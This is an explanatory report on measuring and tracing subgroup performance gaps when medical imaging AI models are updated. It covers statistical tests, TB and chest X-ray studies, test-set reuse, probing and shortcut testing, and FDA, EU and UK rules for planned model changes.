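The same counts, made separately for each group, show whether a gap has changed. Take the first worked example, in which a model found disease in 180 of 200 patients in group A and 70 of 100 in group B, and suppose an update gives these invented results:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Patients with the disease | 200 | 100 |
| Found by both versions | 172 | 66 |
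| Gained | 12 | 14 |
| Lost | 8 | 4 |
| Missed by both versions | 8 | 16 |
| Sensitivity, old version | 90% | 70% |
| Sensitivity, new version | 92% | 80% |

The gap has fallen from 20 points to 12. The improvement is significant in group B (about a 3% chance of a split that uneven) but not in group A. It would be tempting to conclude that the update narrowed the gap, but neither of those tests compares the groups with each other. The right quantity is the difference between the two changes, 10 − 2 = 8 points. For each group, the standard error of the change is:

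√(gained + lost − (gained − lost)²/n) / n

The standard error of the change is 2.2 points in group A and 4.1 in group B, which combine to √(2.2² + 4.1²) = 4.7. The estimated reduction in the gap is therefore 8 ± 9 points, using about two standard errors, so the gap may not have shrunk at all. The new version also repeated 16 of the 30 old misses in group B but only 8 of the 20 in group A, which gives auditors a short list of scans to examine.

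These calculations count each patient once. If some patients have several scans, the intervals must allow for it, as Larsen and colleagues did by resampling women instead of individual examinations.

### Gaps in tuberculosis software

Studies of TB software offer some of the best evidence on how gaps change between commercial versions. Nzimande and colleagues reported these AUCs for CAD4TB, using laboratory tests of sputum as the reference:

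| Patients | Version 6 | Version 7 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Under 35 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| 60 and over | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| No previous TB | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Previous TB | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| Men | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Women | 0.80 | 0.86 |

All six groups improved. The age gap stayed at 0.13, the gap for previous TB shrank from 0.19 to 0.13, and the gap between men and women disappeared, although it had not been statistically significant in version 6. The team tested for gaps within each version but did not test whether the gaps changed from one version to the next, so the smaller changes could be due to chance.

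The improvement for people with previous TB is more convincing because other studies found it too. In Codlin's comparison, the AUC rose from 0.67 to 0.73 for these patients and stayed at 0.81 for everyone else. Qin and colleagues tested two versions each of CAD4TB and a third product, qXR, on 12,890 X-rays from Dhaka. Both new versions did better than the old ones in every group, but they still did worse in older patients and those with previous TB than in other patients.

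Part of the remaining gap probably comes from the images. The radiologists in Qin's study correctly cleared 67% of TB-free patients with no history of the disease, but only 38% of those who had had it before. A model may therefore do worse on patients with a history of TB even if its first training set was well balanced. Another gap disappeared with CAD4TB version 7. The other three versions in the study, like the radiologists, did worse on patients referred by public clinics than on those who came on their own.

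Codlin's results also show why a better AUC may not help patients. Most of the gain came at thresholds where the software would find only 25% to 75% of TB cases, and screening programs would normally aim to find more. At 90% sensitivity, the two versions were about equally accurate.

None of these TB studies counted how many of the old version's missed cases the new version also missed in each patient group. Larsen and colleagues counted repeated misses, but by cancer type rather than demographic group. Without that count for each demographic group, it is hard to tell whether a gap persists because the new version misses the same patients or different patients from the same group.

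### Overall accuracy and leveling down

Overall accuracy, like the average error in training, can improve while the model gets worse for a small group. Accuracy within each group can also mislead. In Stanley and colleagues' artificial brain scans, when the planted trait was next to the diseased region, the model was 88% accurate for brains with the trait and 87% accurate for those without. Its sensitivity, however, was 94% for brains with the trait and 74% for those without. The accuracies were similar because the model also raised more false alarms for brains with the trait.

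A gap can also narrow because the model gets worse for the group it had performed best on, called leveling down. In the worked example, the gap fell to 12 points as sensitivity rose to 92% in group A and 80% in group B. A version with sensitivities of 80% and 68% would have the same gap but would miss 24 more patients in A and 12 more in B.

A new version often improves results for one group and worsens them for another. When Stanley and colleagues reweighted the training images, sensitivity rose from 74% to 85% in brains without the trait but fell from 94% to 84% in brains with it. Whether that is an improvement depends on how many patients are in each group and how harmful a missed diagnosis is. In Codlin's study, the AUC gap between men and women narrowed from 0.07 to 0.03, mostly because the program improved in men, but the AUC for women also fell slightly, from 0.80 to 0.79. Auditors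 should therefore report each group's results alongside the gap, and treat a fall in any group as a separate finding.

### Reusing the locked test set

A locked test set becomes less trustworthy each time developers use its results to choose the next version. They may keep changes that happen to suit those patients, even if nobody trains on the images. *Test data reuse for evaluation of adaptive machine learning algorithms* (Gossmann, Sahiner and Pezeshk, 2018) showed in simulations that this can happen even when developers receive only one overall performance figure. Thresholdout, a method that adds noise to the reported result, substantially reduced the problem. *Test Data Reuse for the Evaluation of Continuously Evolving Classification Algorithms* (Gossmann, Pezeshk and colleagues, 2021) studied the same problem for models judged by AUC.

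The damage can be large when the test set is small. Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, simulated a developer who tested 50 changes on the same 100 cases. The original model was already the best possible, so every change made it worse. The developer learned only whether each change had passed, and when one did, made further changes in the same direction. With an ordinary test at the 10% level each time, at least one inferior version passed in 75% of simulations. By the end, the tests indicated that AUC had improved by at least 0.02, but it had fallen by 0.025 on average.

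A stricter test prevents this but may reject good updates. Each pass or fail can lead the developer to try a different next version, so 15 rounds allow for 32,767 possible versions. Dividing a 10% risk of error equally among them leaves about 0.0003% for each. Feng and colleagues' methods waste less of this allowance by passing an approved version's share on to later tests and accounting for the fact that successive versions are usually similar. In a simulation with 800 test cases and mostly helpful updates, equal division approved an average of two updates, while their best method approved 5.5. That method requires developers to write down in advance how they plan to update the model.

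Evidence from outside medicine is more reassuring. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) describes new test sets that researchers built for ImageNet and another popular image collection. Models scored lower on the new images, but those that had done better on the old test set also did better on the new one, so years of reuse had caused little or no overfitting of this kind. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* likewise finds little sign of serious overfitting across more than a hundred public competitions.

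These results may not carry over to a small patient group. ImageNet has tens of thousands of test images, while a hospital may have 50 diseased patients from one group. The simulated developer was also trying to exploit the test set, unlike most real developers. But an audit that reports 30 group results for every version gives developers far more to adjust to than a single pass or fail. It is safer if someone outside the development team holds the locked test set, and if auditors confirm any improvement in a small group on recent patients the developers have not yet used for testing.

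### Missing records and faulty labels

Hospitals often have no record of some patients' race or other traits, and leaving these patients out of an audit can distort the results. Suppose 100 patients in group B have the disease and the model finds 70 of them, a sensitivity of 70%. The hospital did not record the group for 30 of the 100, and the model finds only 15 of those 30, perhaps because they arrived as emergencies and had poor images. If they are left out, the audit would give a sensitivity of 79%, because the model finds 55 of the other 70.

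The auditors cannot know which group the 30 patients belong to, but they can calculate the lowest and highest sensitivity group B could have. If only the 15 patients the model missed belonged to group B, its sensitivity would be 55/85, or 65%. If only the 15 the model found belonged to it, its sensitivity would be 70/85, or 82%. When the range is this wide, collecting the missing records will help more than running further tests. Auditors should also report results separately for patients with no recorded group. Nzimande and colleagues' comparison by HIV status left out 511 people whose status was unknown, including 23 of the 288 who had TB. TB was about as common in these people as in the rest, but this does not show that the program read their X-rays equally well.

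When records put patients in the wrong group, the gap between groups usually looks smaller. Suppose two groups have equal numbers of diseased patients, and the model's sensitivity is 90% for one group and 70% for the other. If the records place a random fifth of each group in the other, an audit will measure sensitivities of 86% and 74%, and the 20-point gap will look like 12 points. A new version of the model could therefore appear fairer simply because the hospital's records had become less accurate.

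Errors in the disease labels can favor the old version. In the earlier example, 14 diseased patients in group B had healthy labels because the first model had missed them. If a new version correctly flags ten of these patients, the audit will count ten false alarms. An update that corrects an inherited bias could therefore look worse than the model it replaces.

The choice of whom to test can cause a similar problem. In Codlin's study, 30,135 people had X-rays but only 3,231 had the sputum test, mostly because a radiologist had seen signs of TB. If radiologists overlooked TB more often in one group, more of that group's cases would be missing from the test set, which couldn't show whether any version detected them. Everyone in Qin's study was asked for sputum whatever the X-ray showed, so it largely avoids this problem.

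When laboratory tests are not possible, specialists who have not seen either version's output can review the scans. To compare two versions, they can begin with the patients on whom the versions disagree, since the McNemar test uses only those cases. Measuring each version's sensitivity still requires the random check of unflagged patients described earlier.

### Groups that nobody thought to list

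Comparing groups chosen in advance will not reveal a failure in a group that nobody considered. Liu, Glocker and colleagues (2022), in *The medical algorithmic audit*, propose a broader process that includes a search for such groups. It has five stages:

1. Scoping: define what the model is for and what harm it could do.
2. Mapping: trace how scans reach the model and how staff use its answers, then rank the possible failures by severity and likelihood.
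3. Collecting material: gather the model, test data, descriptions of the training data and earlier evaluations. For an updated model, this includes records of what changed between versions.
4. Testing: examine individual errors, compare subgroups and try inputs designed to make the model fail.
5. Reflection: decide whether to keep, change, restrict or withdraw the model, and plan the next audit.

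Their main example is a model that detects hip fractures. Its overall error rate was 2.5%, but the auditors found that patients with abnormal bones or joints appeared unusually often among the errors. No label identified these patients, so the team labeled all of them in the test data. The error rate in this group was 50%.

Reviewing errors is especially useful after an update, because a new version may fail for different reasons. In the spine study, the old version's false alarms came mostly from the disks between the vertebrae, while the new version's came mostly from normal features and wear in the bone. An audit that rechecked only the old failures would have missed this change.

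Liu and colleagues say that subgroup tests can identify patients who may be at risk but cannot establish that they are, because the groups are small and the tests numerous. Any finding should be confirmed in a larger sample. A hospital can do most of this work without seeing the model's code or weights if it can submit scans and receive the results. It also needs access to the old version, which the maker may withdraw when the new one arrives. In their buyers' guide, *To buy or not to buy* (2021), Omoumi, Ducarouge and colleagues advise hospitals to ask whether a changing model's results are comparable with those of previous versions, and to request evidence that the maker has looked for hidden subgroups. A hospital could also ask for continued access to old versions in its contract.

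Liu and colleagues recommend agreeing in advance on a minimum performance below which the hospital stops using the model. For a small group, the rule has to allow for uncertainty. If the minimum sensitivity is 75% and the audit finds 80% in 50 patients, the true sensitivity could still be below the minimum. Stopping use of the model for that group alone may protect its patients, but Liu and colleagues warn that such restrictions can create a two-tier service in which some groups receive worse care.

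## Tracing a disparity to the first training set

A performance gap between patient subgroups in an updated model may come from the first training set, later data, or the choice of test patients. The best way to find out is to repeat the training with an unskewed first training set and see how much of the gap disappears. Developers who no longer have the first data must use weaker tests, most of which can show how a gap arises but not which dataset caused it.

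### The controlled comparison

Developers train one first model on the skewed data and another on a balanced version of the same size. They give both models the same update, using the same images, number of training steps and rule for setting the threshold, and test both on the same patients. They can add a third model that learns from the update data alone. Suppose the models end with these gaps in sensitivity:

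| First training set | Images in first training set | Images in update | Final gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Skewed | 10,000 | 2,000 | 12 points |
| Balanced | 10,000 | 2,000 | 4 points |
| None | 0 | 2,000 | 9 points |

The inherited bias is 12 − 4 = 8 points, and the other 4 points have some other cause.

Comparing the skewed start with the model that had no first training set would give a difference of only 3 points (12 − 9), but that difference also reflects the amount of training data. A model trained on 2,000 images instead of 12,000 may have too few examples of the smaller group, which widens its gap and makes the inherited bias look too small. A small dataset can also make the inherited bias look too large, because a model that performs barely better than chance has a small gap.

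A balanced set of the same size may be hard to assemble. If only 1,000 of the original 10,000 images come from group B, the largest balanced set has 2,000 images. Developers can cut the skewed set to the same size, with 1,800 images from group A and 200 from group B. This keeps the comparison fair, but both models will be weaker than the one in use and may inherit a different amount of bias. Apart from the skew under test, the two sets should also match in prevalence, image quality and the source of their labels.

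Salman and colleagues used this design in their experiment on faces, as did Lee and colleagues when they varied the bias of the first task and kept the second unbiased. Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection*, came close to it in medical imaging, with the same diagnosis in both rounds of training. They generated artificial chest CT images of people with and without COVID-19. One set of 58,499 images copied the mix of sex, age and diagnosis in the real training data. The other had 40,000 images, 2,000 for each of the 20 combinations of sex, age band and diagnosis.

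The team trained the same type of network on each set, then fine-tuned each network on 1% to 100% of the real training images, with five random seeds. They scored the networks with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect classification and 0 for guessing. Networks first trained on the realistic mix scored about 0.12 lower than those first trained on the balanced one, even after fine-tuning on all 58,499 real images.

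This is good evidence that a first training set can have a lasting effect, but weaker evidence that demographic skew caused it. The balanced set was also balanced by diagnosis and was about a third smaller. It may also have been poorly balanced by age. In similar sets from the same generator, a separate classifier identified the requested age band for only about a third of the images, compared with 20% by guessing. The reported results are average and worst-group scores, which do not give a gap in sensitivity.

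Dataset size also complicates Lotfinia and colleagues' comparison of encoders, because their ordinary training set had 180,300 X-rays and their racially balanced one had 27,880. Switching to the balanced set significantly changed the racial gap in false positive rate in 15 of 78 pairs of models, widening it in seven and narrowing it in eight.

Developers can also find out which kind of skew matters through controlled experiments that change one property of the data at a time. *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation* (2025) does this for models that outline structures in medical images. A performance gap between age groups was present even with equal numbers from each group. Changing label quality had no meaningful effect on the gap, but training on biased labels made it worse.

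### Random variation between runs

A number called the random seed determines the parts of training left to chance, such as the starting weights and the order of the images. Two models that differ only in their seed can have different gaps between groups. *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness* (2023) cites research on language models in which changing only the seed greatly changed how fairly a model performed. In *An Empirical Investigation into Benchmarking Model Multiplicity for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a study of image classifiers, the seed affected a group's accuracy more than the choice of training settings did, and the variation was even larger for combinations of groups.

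The effect was smaller in Lotfinia and colleagues' chest X-ray models. Across three seeds, the largest and smallest racial gaps in false positive rate typically differed by 1.3 percentage points. Even so, one or two points of apparent inherited bias between a single pair of models could easily be due to chance.

Developers should therefore repeat the whole comparison with several random seeds. Suppose five pairs of models give differences of 11, 4, 9, 5 and 11 points. The average is 8, with a 95% interval of about 4 to 12. This interval reflects only the randomness in training. Developers also need to allow for sampling error in the test patients, and the test set must include as many diseased patients from small groups as it would for any other comparison of versions.

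### Old versions and edited images

Developers who lack the first training data can still run each stored version of the model on the same patients. If version 1 had no gap and version 3 has one, the later data or the update method probably created it. If version 1 already had the gap, version 3 may have inherited it, but the update data may have had the same skew and produced the gap anyway.

With stored weights, developers can also repeat the update from a different starting point, such as a public model trained on other hospitals' images. If the gap is then much smaller, the old weights are the likely source. This test provides weaker evidence than a balanced start because the two starting models differ in much more than their skew. Developers can also compare how each version's features differ between patient groups, as Glocker and colleagues did for a proprietary chest X-ray model and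 an ordinary network.

Auditors can test whether a model uses a particular mark by editing test images. For example, they could add a letter to the corner of 200 X-rays that lack it and run the model on both versions. The patients and their diseases stay the same, so any change in the scores comes from the edit. Adding an unrelated mark of the same size to another copy would show whether the model reacts to the letter in particular or to any edit.

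This test can provide evidence of where the model learned the mark if the mark's source is known. If only the hospital that supplied the first training set used that style of letter, and none of the update images have it, the model most likely learned it from the first set.

Patient traits are harder to edit. Lee and colleagues could switch photographs between color and grayscale but considered it too difficult to make a picture of a woman look like a man. An auditor who wanted to change only a patient's race or age on an X-ray would have the same difficulty.

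### Resampling the test set

Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, tested how much of a racial gap comes from differences in age and disease by drawing new test sets in which racial groups had equal numbers, similar ages and the same disease prevalence. They drew the same image more than once where necessary. Their networks were of the same type as CheXNet, and they set each threshold to give an overall false positive rate of 20%. These are the results for the Boston images:

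| Measure | Test set | Asian | Black | White |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| False positive rate, "no finding" | Original | 17% | 25% | 19% |
| False positive rate, "no finding" | Resampled | 19% | 21% | 20% |
| Sensitivity, pleural effusion | Original | 84% | 79% | 84% |
| Sensitivity, pleural effusion | Resampled | 82% | 80% | 85% |

On the original images, the model wrongly classified 25% of X-rays from sick Black patients as healthy, compared with 19% of those from sick white patients. Resampling reduced this gap from 6 percentage points to 1. Prevalence alone does not change this error rate, so the reduction probably came from matching the patients' ages and the mix of diseases among those who were ill. The gap in sensitivity for pleural effusion between Black and white patients stayed at 5 points, so differences in age and prevalence do not explain it.

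A gap that disappears after resampling may still be inherited from the first training set. If matching the racial groups by age removes a racial gap, the model may still do worse on young patients because its first training set included too few young patients who were ill.

Glocker and colleagues also tested each model on the other hospital's images. The model trained on Stanford images wrongly classified 25% of Boston X-rays from sick Black patients as healthy, and 19% of those from sick white patients. The model trained on Boston images had the same error rates. They suggest the makeup of the test set may explain the disparity. However, white patients supplied 78% of the Stanford images and 77% of the Boston ones, so swapping the training sets could not reveal a bias caused by this shared skew.

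### Encoding a trait and using it

A probe tests whether a model's features contain information about a patient's group. Auditors freeze the network, replace its last layer with one that predicts the group, and train only that layer. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* reports that probes could predict age, race and sex from the features of models trained to detect disease in X-rays and in images of eyes and skin. Wang and colleagues took a probe's success as a sign that a model had incorporated demographic shortcuts.

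Glocker and colleagues' results weaken that interpretation. They used probes to recognize Black patients in the Stanford images from the features of four networks:

| What the network had learned from | AUC for recognizing Black patients |
|---|---:|
| X-rays of all patients | 0.78 |
| X-rays of white patients only | 0.79 |
| Everyday photographs | 0.78 |
| Nothing (random weights) | 0.67 |

The network trained on everyday photographs had no X-rays in its training data, so it could not have learned a link between race and disease. Its features were still general enough for a new last layer to separate the racial groups.

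Two tasks can also share features without affecting each other. Suppose a network has two features, *x* and *y*. It scores disease as *x* + *y*, while *x* − *y* is positive in group A and negative in group B. A patient with *x* = 3 and *y* = 1 gets the same disease score as a patient with *x* = 1 and *y* = 3. A probe would place the first patient in group A and the second in group B, but the difference it detects has no effect on their disease scores.

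Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, measured the encoding of patient traits separately from their use in diagnosis. They took frozen features from six pretrained networks and subtracted the part that a linear formula could predict from a trait. They then trained a new classifier on what was left and recorded how far its diagnostic AUC fell.

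| Trait | AUC for recognizing the trait | Fall in diagnostic AUC after removing it |
|---|---:|---:|
| Sex | 0.94 | Less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or white) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.77 | 0.018 |

The networks encoded sex most clearly, but the classifiers hardly depended on it. Removing heart failure, atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat) and age together lowered AUC by 0.026 but did not narrow the gaps by sex or age.

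The method removes only linear traces of a trait. After the removal, a more flexible probe could still recover sex with an AUC of 0.97 and race with an AUC of 0.91. Removing a trait could also leave overall AUC almost unchanged if the trait mainly shifts one group's scores relative to the shared threshold. The results are therefore good evidence that encoding a trait and using it can differ, but they do not prove that the networks ignore sex and race.

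### Shortcut testing

A stronger test changes how clearly the network encodes a trait and checks whether the gap changes too. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, did this for age in networks that detect pleural effusion on NIH chest X-rays. It has four steps:

1. Add a second output that predicts the patient's age from the same features.
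2. Vary how strongly this output influences training. A positive setting makes the features represent age more clearly, and a negative one makes them represent it less clearly. The team used 25 settings with five seeds each, giving 125 networks.
3. Measure each network's encoding of age with a probe, and its age gap by how the odds of a flag change with age among patients with the same diagnosis.
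4. Check whether networks that encode age more clearly also have larger gaps. If they do, the networks are probably using age as a shortcut.

The team tried the method on the original training data and two altered versions. A positive correlation in the table means the gap grew as the model encoded age more strongly.

| Training data | Average age difference between patients with and without effusion | Correlation between encoding and gap |
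|---|---:|---:|
| Original | 3 years | 0.22 |
| Biased | 11 years | 0.67 |
| Balanced | Approximately none | −0.12 (not significant) |

The amount of age information a network encoded was, by itself, a poor predictor of the gap. Among networks that let a probe predict age with an average error of about nine years, the odds of a flag changed by 1.6% per decade of age after balanced training and by 47% after biased training.

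Brown and colleagues also tested a skin model that was less sensitive to acne in older patients. Patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than the others, so the model seemed likely to be using age as a shortcut. However, the correlation between how strongly the model encoded age and the size of the sensitivity gap was not significant. The team suggests that acne may look different in older patients, or that the labels or images may vary in quality. A weak shortcut remains possible, because the correlation was 0.18, not far below the 0.22 that they counted as evidence of a shortcut for effusion.

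Shortcut testing requires the age or another trait of enough patients to measure the gap reliably, and the computing power to train many networks. The added output must also produce a wide range in how strongly the networks encode the trait. Developers who have lost the first training set can run the test during an update, starting from the stored weights. A positive result would then show that the updated model uses the trait, but it could have learned to do so from either dataset.

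*ShortKit-ML*, a software toolkit for medical image features, combines probes, measures of group gaps and other tests for shortcuts. Using several tests is sensible because each can miss something, but agreement between them does not show which dataset caused a shortcut.

### Checking audits on planted biases

Researchers can check these methods on images where they already know the cause of the gap, such as Stanley and colleagues' artificial brain scans with and without a planted group trait. The team trained networks on both versions with the same five seeds, then subtracted the gap found without the trait, about 1 percentage point.

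Stanley and colleagues found that a disparity can remain even when a probe can no longer detect the trait. They retrained the network to remove information about the trait until a probe did no better than chance. With the trait near the diseased region, the gap in sensitivity was still 12 points wider than without the trait, and the gap in false positive rate was 16 points wider. Glocker and colleagues argue that a model must encode a trait to use it, which would make a failed probe evidence that the model doesn't use the trait. Stanley and colleagues' result suggests that auditors should still remeasure the gap after a probe fails.

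In another experiment, the team trained a separate model for each group. On scans without the trait, the models differed in sensitivity by 23 points because disease was much more common in one group's training images than in the other's. An auditor who had only scans with the trait might have blamed the trait for this gap.

The team also checked saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influence a model's score. The maps highlighted the region with the planted trait, and highlighted it less after treatments that removed the gap. The maps are harder to interpret with real scans because auditors usually do not know which regions should matter.

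Stanley and colleagues did not fine-tune their networks, but other researchers could train one network on scans with the trait and another on the matching scans without it, then fine-tune both on the same new scans. This would measure the inherited bias directly, and the researchers could then check which of the weaker tests detect it. A test that detects it might still fail on real patients, whose scans contain many overlapping traits and diseases.

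### What an outside auditor can conclude

An auditor who can only submit scans and read the results can measure a disparity, resample the patients and try edited images, but these tests rarely show where the disparity came from. Two models could give identical scores for every scan even though one learned the disparity from its first training set and the other from its update, and no test of those scores could tell them apart.

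Records of how developers built the model can help narrow down the source of a disparity. Suppose they show that disease was too common in group A and too rare in group B in the first training set, as in the earlier example of two groups and one threshold. An auditor with scores and reliable diagnoses could check whether the model still overestimates risk in A and underestimates it in B. If the two groups had equal prevalence in the update data, that pattern would be strong evidence that the disparity came from the first training set.

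| Record | What an auditor could check with it |
|---|---|
| Description of the first training set, with counts by group, diagnosis, scanner and view, and the source of the labels | Whether it had a skew that could explain the gap |
| The same description for each update | Whether later data had the same skew |
| List of training images | Whether any test images were also used in training |
| Version history, including which layers, thresholds and methods against forgetting changed | How the gap could have passed from one version to the next |
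| Stored weights for every version | When the gap appeared, and whether the same update from another start also produces it |
| First images and labels, with the training code and seeds | How much of the gap is inherited, using the controlled comparison |

Researchers can use a list of training file names to check whether a model was trained on their test images. The makers of RAD-DINO, a chest X-ray encoder, published the file names of its training images, and Lotfinia and colleagues found 114,625 of their 125,992 chest X-ray test images on the list. When they repeated their analysis without RAD-DINO and another encoder trained on the same collections, the racial gaps in false positive rate remained in most models.

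A developer that has to delete its first training set could first train a second model on a balanced version of the data and keep the weights of both models. It could then apply every later update to both and compare their disparities without needing the original images.

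## What regulators require when an imaging model is updated

In the United States, a maker can update an authorized imaging model without a new review if the regulator has approved a plan for the change in advance. The regulator recommends that these plans cover patient groups, but no general rule requires a maker to test performance by sex, age and race at every update. From August 2028, European Union law will require makers of medical devices to examine their models' training data for bias. The United Kingdom does not yet have a law that provides for approving planned model changes in advance.

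### Change plans in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software. Makers normally need a new authorization for any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. They document smaller changes in their own records.

Since December 2022, section 515C of the federal device law has offered another route, the predetermined change control plan. The maker describes future changes in its application for authorization, and if the FDA authorizes the plan, the maker can later make those changes without applying again. Plans are optional, and the changes must stay within the device's intended use.

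The FDA's current advice is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which replaced the 2024 edition. The agency removed the earlier edition's references to Biden-era AI policy, according to The FDA Group's *RA/QA News Roll* (2025). One of these was a footnote recommending that makers consider traits such as disability and national origin as well as race, sex and age. The new edition still covers representative data and reducing bias, according to Brown and Szewczyk's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025).

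In the 2024 edition, a plan has three parts:

1. Description of modifications: the maker lists each change and the reason for it. It states how often updates will happen, whether software will make them automatically, and whether every hospital will get the same version.
2. Modification protocol: the maker explains how it will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it. It sets the pass marks in advance. If an update fails because of the change itself, the maker must record the failure and not release the update.
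3. Impact assessment: the maker weighs the benefits and risks of each change, including unintended bias, and then of all the changes together.

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is a program that looks for misplaced feeding tubes on chest X-rays. Under the plan, its maker can retrain it for higher sensitivity and to make it work with more X-ray machines. If the maker then uses the same images to train the program to detect pneumothorax, that change needs a new application, even if the new function is just as accurate, because it was not in the plan.

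A maker can also use a plan to correct a model's weakness in one patient group. The FDA's example is retraining a model on a larger dataset for a subpopulation that previously had too little data.

### Patient groups across successive updates

The FDA's 2024 edition recommends that training and test data represent the intended patients by race, ethnicity, disease severity, sex and age, including combinations of these. The test data should generally come from different hospitals than the training data. The FDA also suggests that makers answer questions such as which high-risk subgroups they will test, how they will notice a change in a subgroup's results after release, how they will tell users about known biases, and how they will keep a test set trustworthy if they use it repeatedly.

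The FDA acknowledges that bias may come from historical datasets. It asks makers to explain the relationship between all the data used to train, tune and test the first version and every later one. An auditor tracing inherited bias would want this record, but the FDA does not ask for the controlled comparison that would measure the bias.

Makers should compare each new version with both the original and the version it replaces. Comparing it with the original can reveal small losses that add up over several updates. Suppose a plan allows sensitivity in patients over 80 to fall by up to 3 points, and each of five updates lowers it by 2 points. Every update passes when compared with the previous version, but the total loss is 10 points.

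Comparing an updated model with the original does not show whether the original was good enough. If both have the same 15-point gap between age groups, the update has made nothing worse and may pass. The law creates a similar problem when a manufacturer brings a device to market by showing that it is equivalent to an existing one. If the existing device has a change plan, the FDA must compare the new device with the version it authorized before any changes under the plan. A gap in that version can therefore become part of the standard for later devices.

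### Which parts bind

The FDA's guidance is not legally binding. "Should" in the guidance means a recommendation, and a manufacturer can propose another approach. However, the law lets the FDA require performance standards for changes made under a plan, and the agency can refuse to authorize a plan it considers inadequate.

Once the FDA has authorized a maker's plan for changing a device, the maker has to follow it. Selling a device changed in breach of its plan is generally illegal, and the FDA can seek a seizure or a court order. A maker must therefore test its model on patients over 80 before each release if its plan promises that test, but may have no duty to do so otherwise.

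Some imaging software has stricter rules. For example, FDA regulations for programs that move urgent scans up a radiologist's queue require enough test cases from important cohorts to estimate performance in each. The regulations' examples of what defines a cohort include associated diseases and image acquisition, but not sex, age or race.

In January 2025, the FDA also published broader draft guidance covering AI devices from design to monitoring after release (Al-Faruque, 2025, *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices*). Under the draft, makers would test performance across representative populations, address bias early and watch for drift, according to Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care*. The guidance was still a draft in May 2026, when Chen (2026) published *FDA AI-Enabled Device Software Guidance*. The FDA had placed the final version on its agenda's "B-List",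 for guidance it will publish if resources allow.

### The European Union

The EU regulates imaging software under its Medical Device Regulation. The AI Act, a general law on AI passed in 2024, adds requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include most AI medical devices that need outside certification. Industry groups wanted the EU to apply AI requirements only through the device rules, but lawmakers rejected this in a 2026 revision, as Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* explains.

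The revision took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). It postponed the compliance date for high-risk AI in regulated products, including medical devices, by a year, to 2 August 2028. As of December 2026, makers of imaging models therefore do not yet have to meet the requirements below.

- Training data: Article 10 requires makers to use data that are relevant and sufficiently representative of the intended patients. They must examine the data for biases that could affect health or lead to discrimination, and take appropriate measures against them.
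- Results by group: makers must document how accurate the system is for the specific people or groups on whom they intend hospitals to use it. The Act does not list which groups these are or set a maximum gap between them.
- Feedback loops: if a system keeps learning after release, Article 15 requires makers to reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence its future inputs, and to address any loops that arise.

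Testing for racial bias requires data on race, which EU privacy law treats as especially sensitive. The original AI Act let makers of high-risk systems use such data to detect and correct bias if other data, including synthetic data, was not enough. Makers had to restrict access to the sensitive data and delete it once they had corrected the bias or the retention period had ended. The 2026 revision widened the legal basis for this use, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Deletion protects patients, but it could prevent a maker from repeating the same test on the next version.

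It is unclear whether the representativeness requirement applies to a first training set that the maker has deleted. There is a good case for including the set in the assessment, because it helped produce the current weights. But a maker that kept only summary counts could not re-examine the images or labels.

### The United Kingdom and international principles

UK device law does not yet provide for change plans, although the regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), supports their use, according to its *AI Airlock Post Market Surveillance and PCCPs Simulation Report*. Draft regulations described in Hill Dickinson's *Update to the medical devices regulatory regime* would introduce them and require makers to keep technical documentation for 10 years, or 15 for implants. These records would help auditors reconstruct a model's history, though they need not include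 the training images.

The MHRA has been testing how such plans might work in its AI Airlock, a pilot program for AI devices. The *AI Airlock Phase 2 Programme Report* lists the combination of change plans and monitoring after release as one of three critical, unresolved challenges.

In August 2026, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national regulators, published *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans*. Its plans have much the same three parts as those in the United States. Makers should assess the cumulative effect of all changes "where possible" and keep monitoring it. The principles create no legal requirements and do not mention bias or testing by sex, age or race, so a country that based its rules on them alone could leave out the checks by demographic group that the FDA recommends.

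### One chest X-ray update under both systems

Suppose a maker sells a model that detects pneumothorax in adults. Few patients in its first training set were over 80. The maker fine-tunes the model on new X-rays and tests both versions on the same 1,000 patients with the disease. These results are invented:

| Patients with pneumothorax | Number | Found by old version | Found by new version |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
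| Aged 80 or under | 900 | 810 (90%) | 837 (93%) |
| Over 80 | 100 | 75 (75%) | 70 (70%) |
| All | 1,000 | 885 (88.5%) | 907 (90.7%) |

In the United States, the result depends on the maker's plan. If the plan requires only that overall sensitivity not fall, the update passes, and the maker can release it without a new application. If the plan also requires that sensitivity not fall by more than 3 points in any age group, the update fails. Neither rule would have required the maker to fix the 15-point gap in the old version. A minimum sensitivity of 80% in every age group would have required a fix, but the FDA would probably have asked why the original model was below that minimum.

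If the maker also wanted to offer the model for children, it would need a new application, because children are outside the intended use.

Under the EU's current Medical Device Regulation, the maker would generally need approval from its notified body, an organization that certifies devices, for a change that could affect safety or performance. From August 2028, the AI Act would also require the maker of a new model to examine the data for bias and document accuracy for the relevant groups. If the maker treated patients over 80 as one of those groups, it would have to record the fall from 75% to 70%. The Act sets no limit on the gap, so the maker would then have to decide what measures were appropriate.

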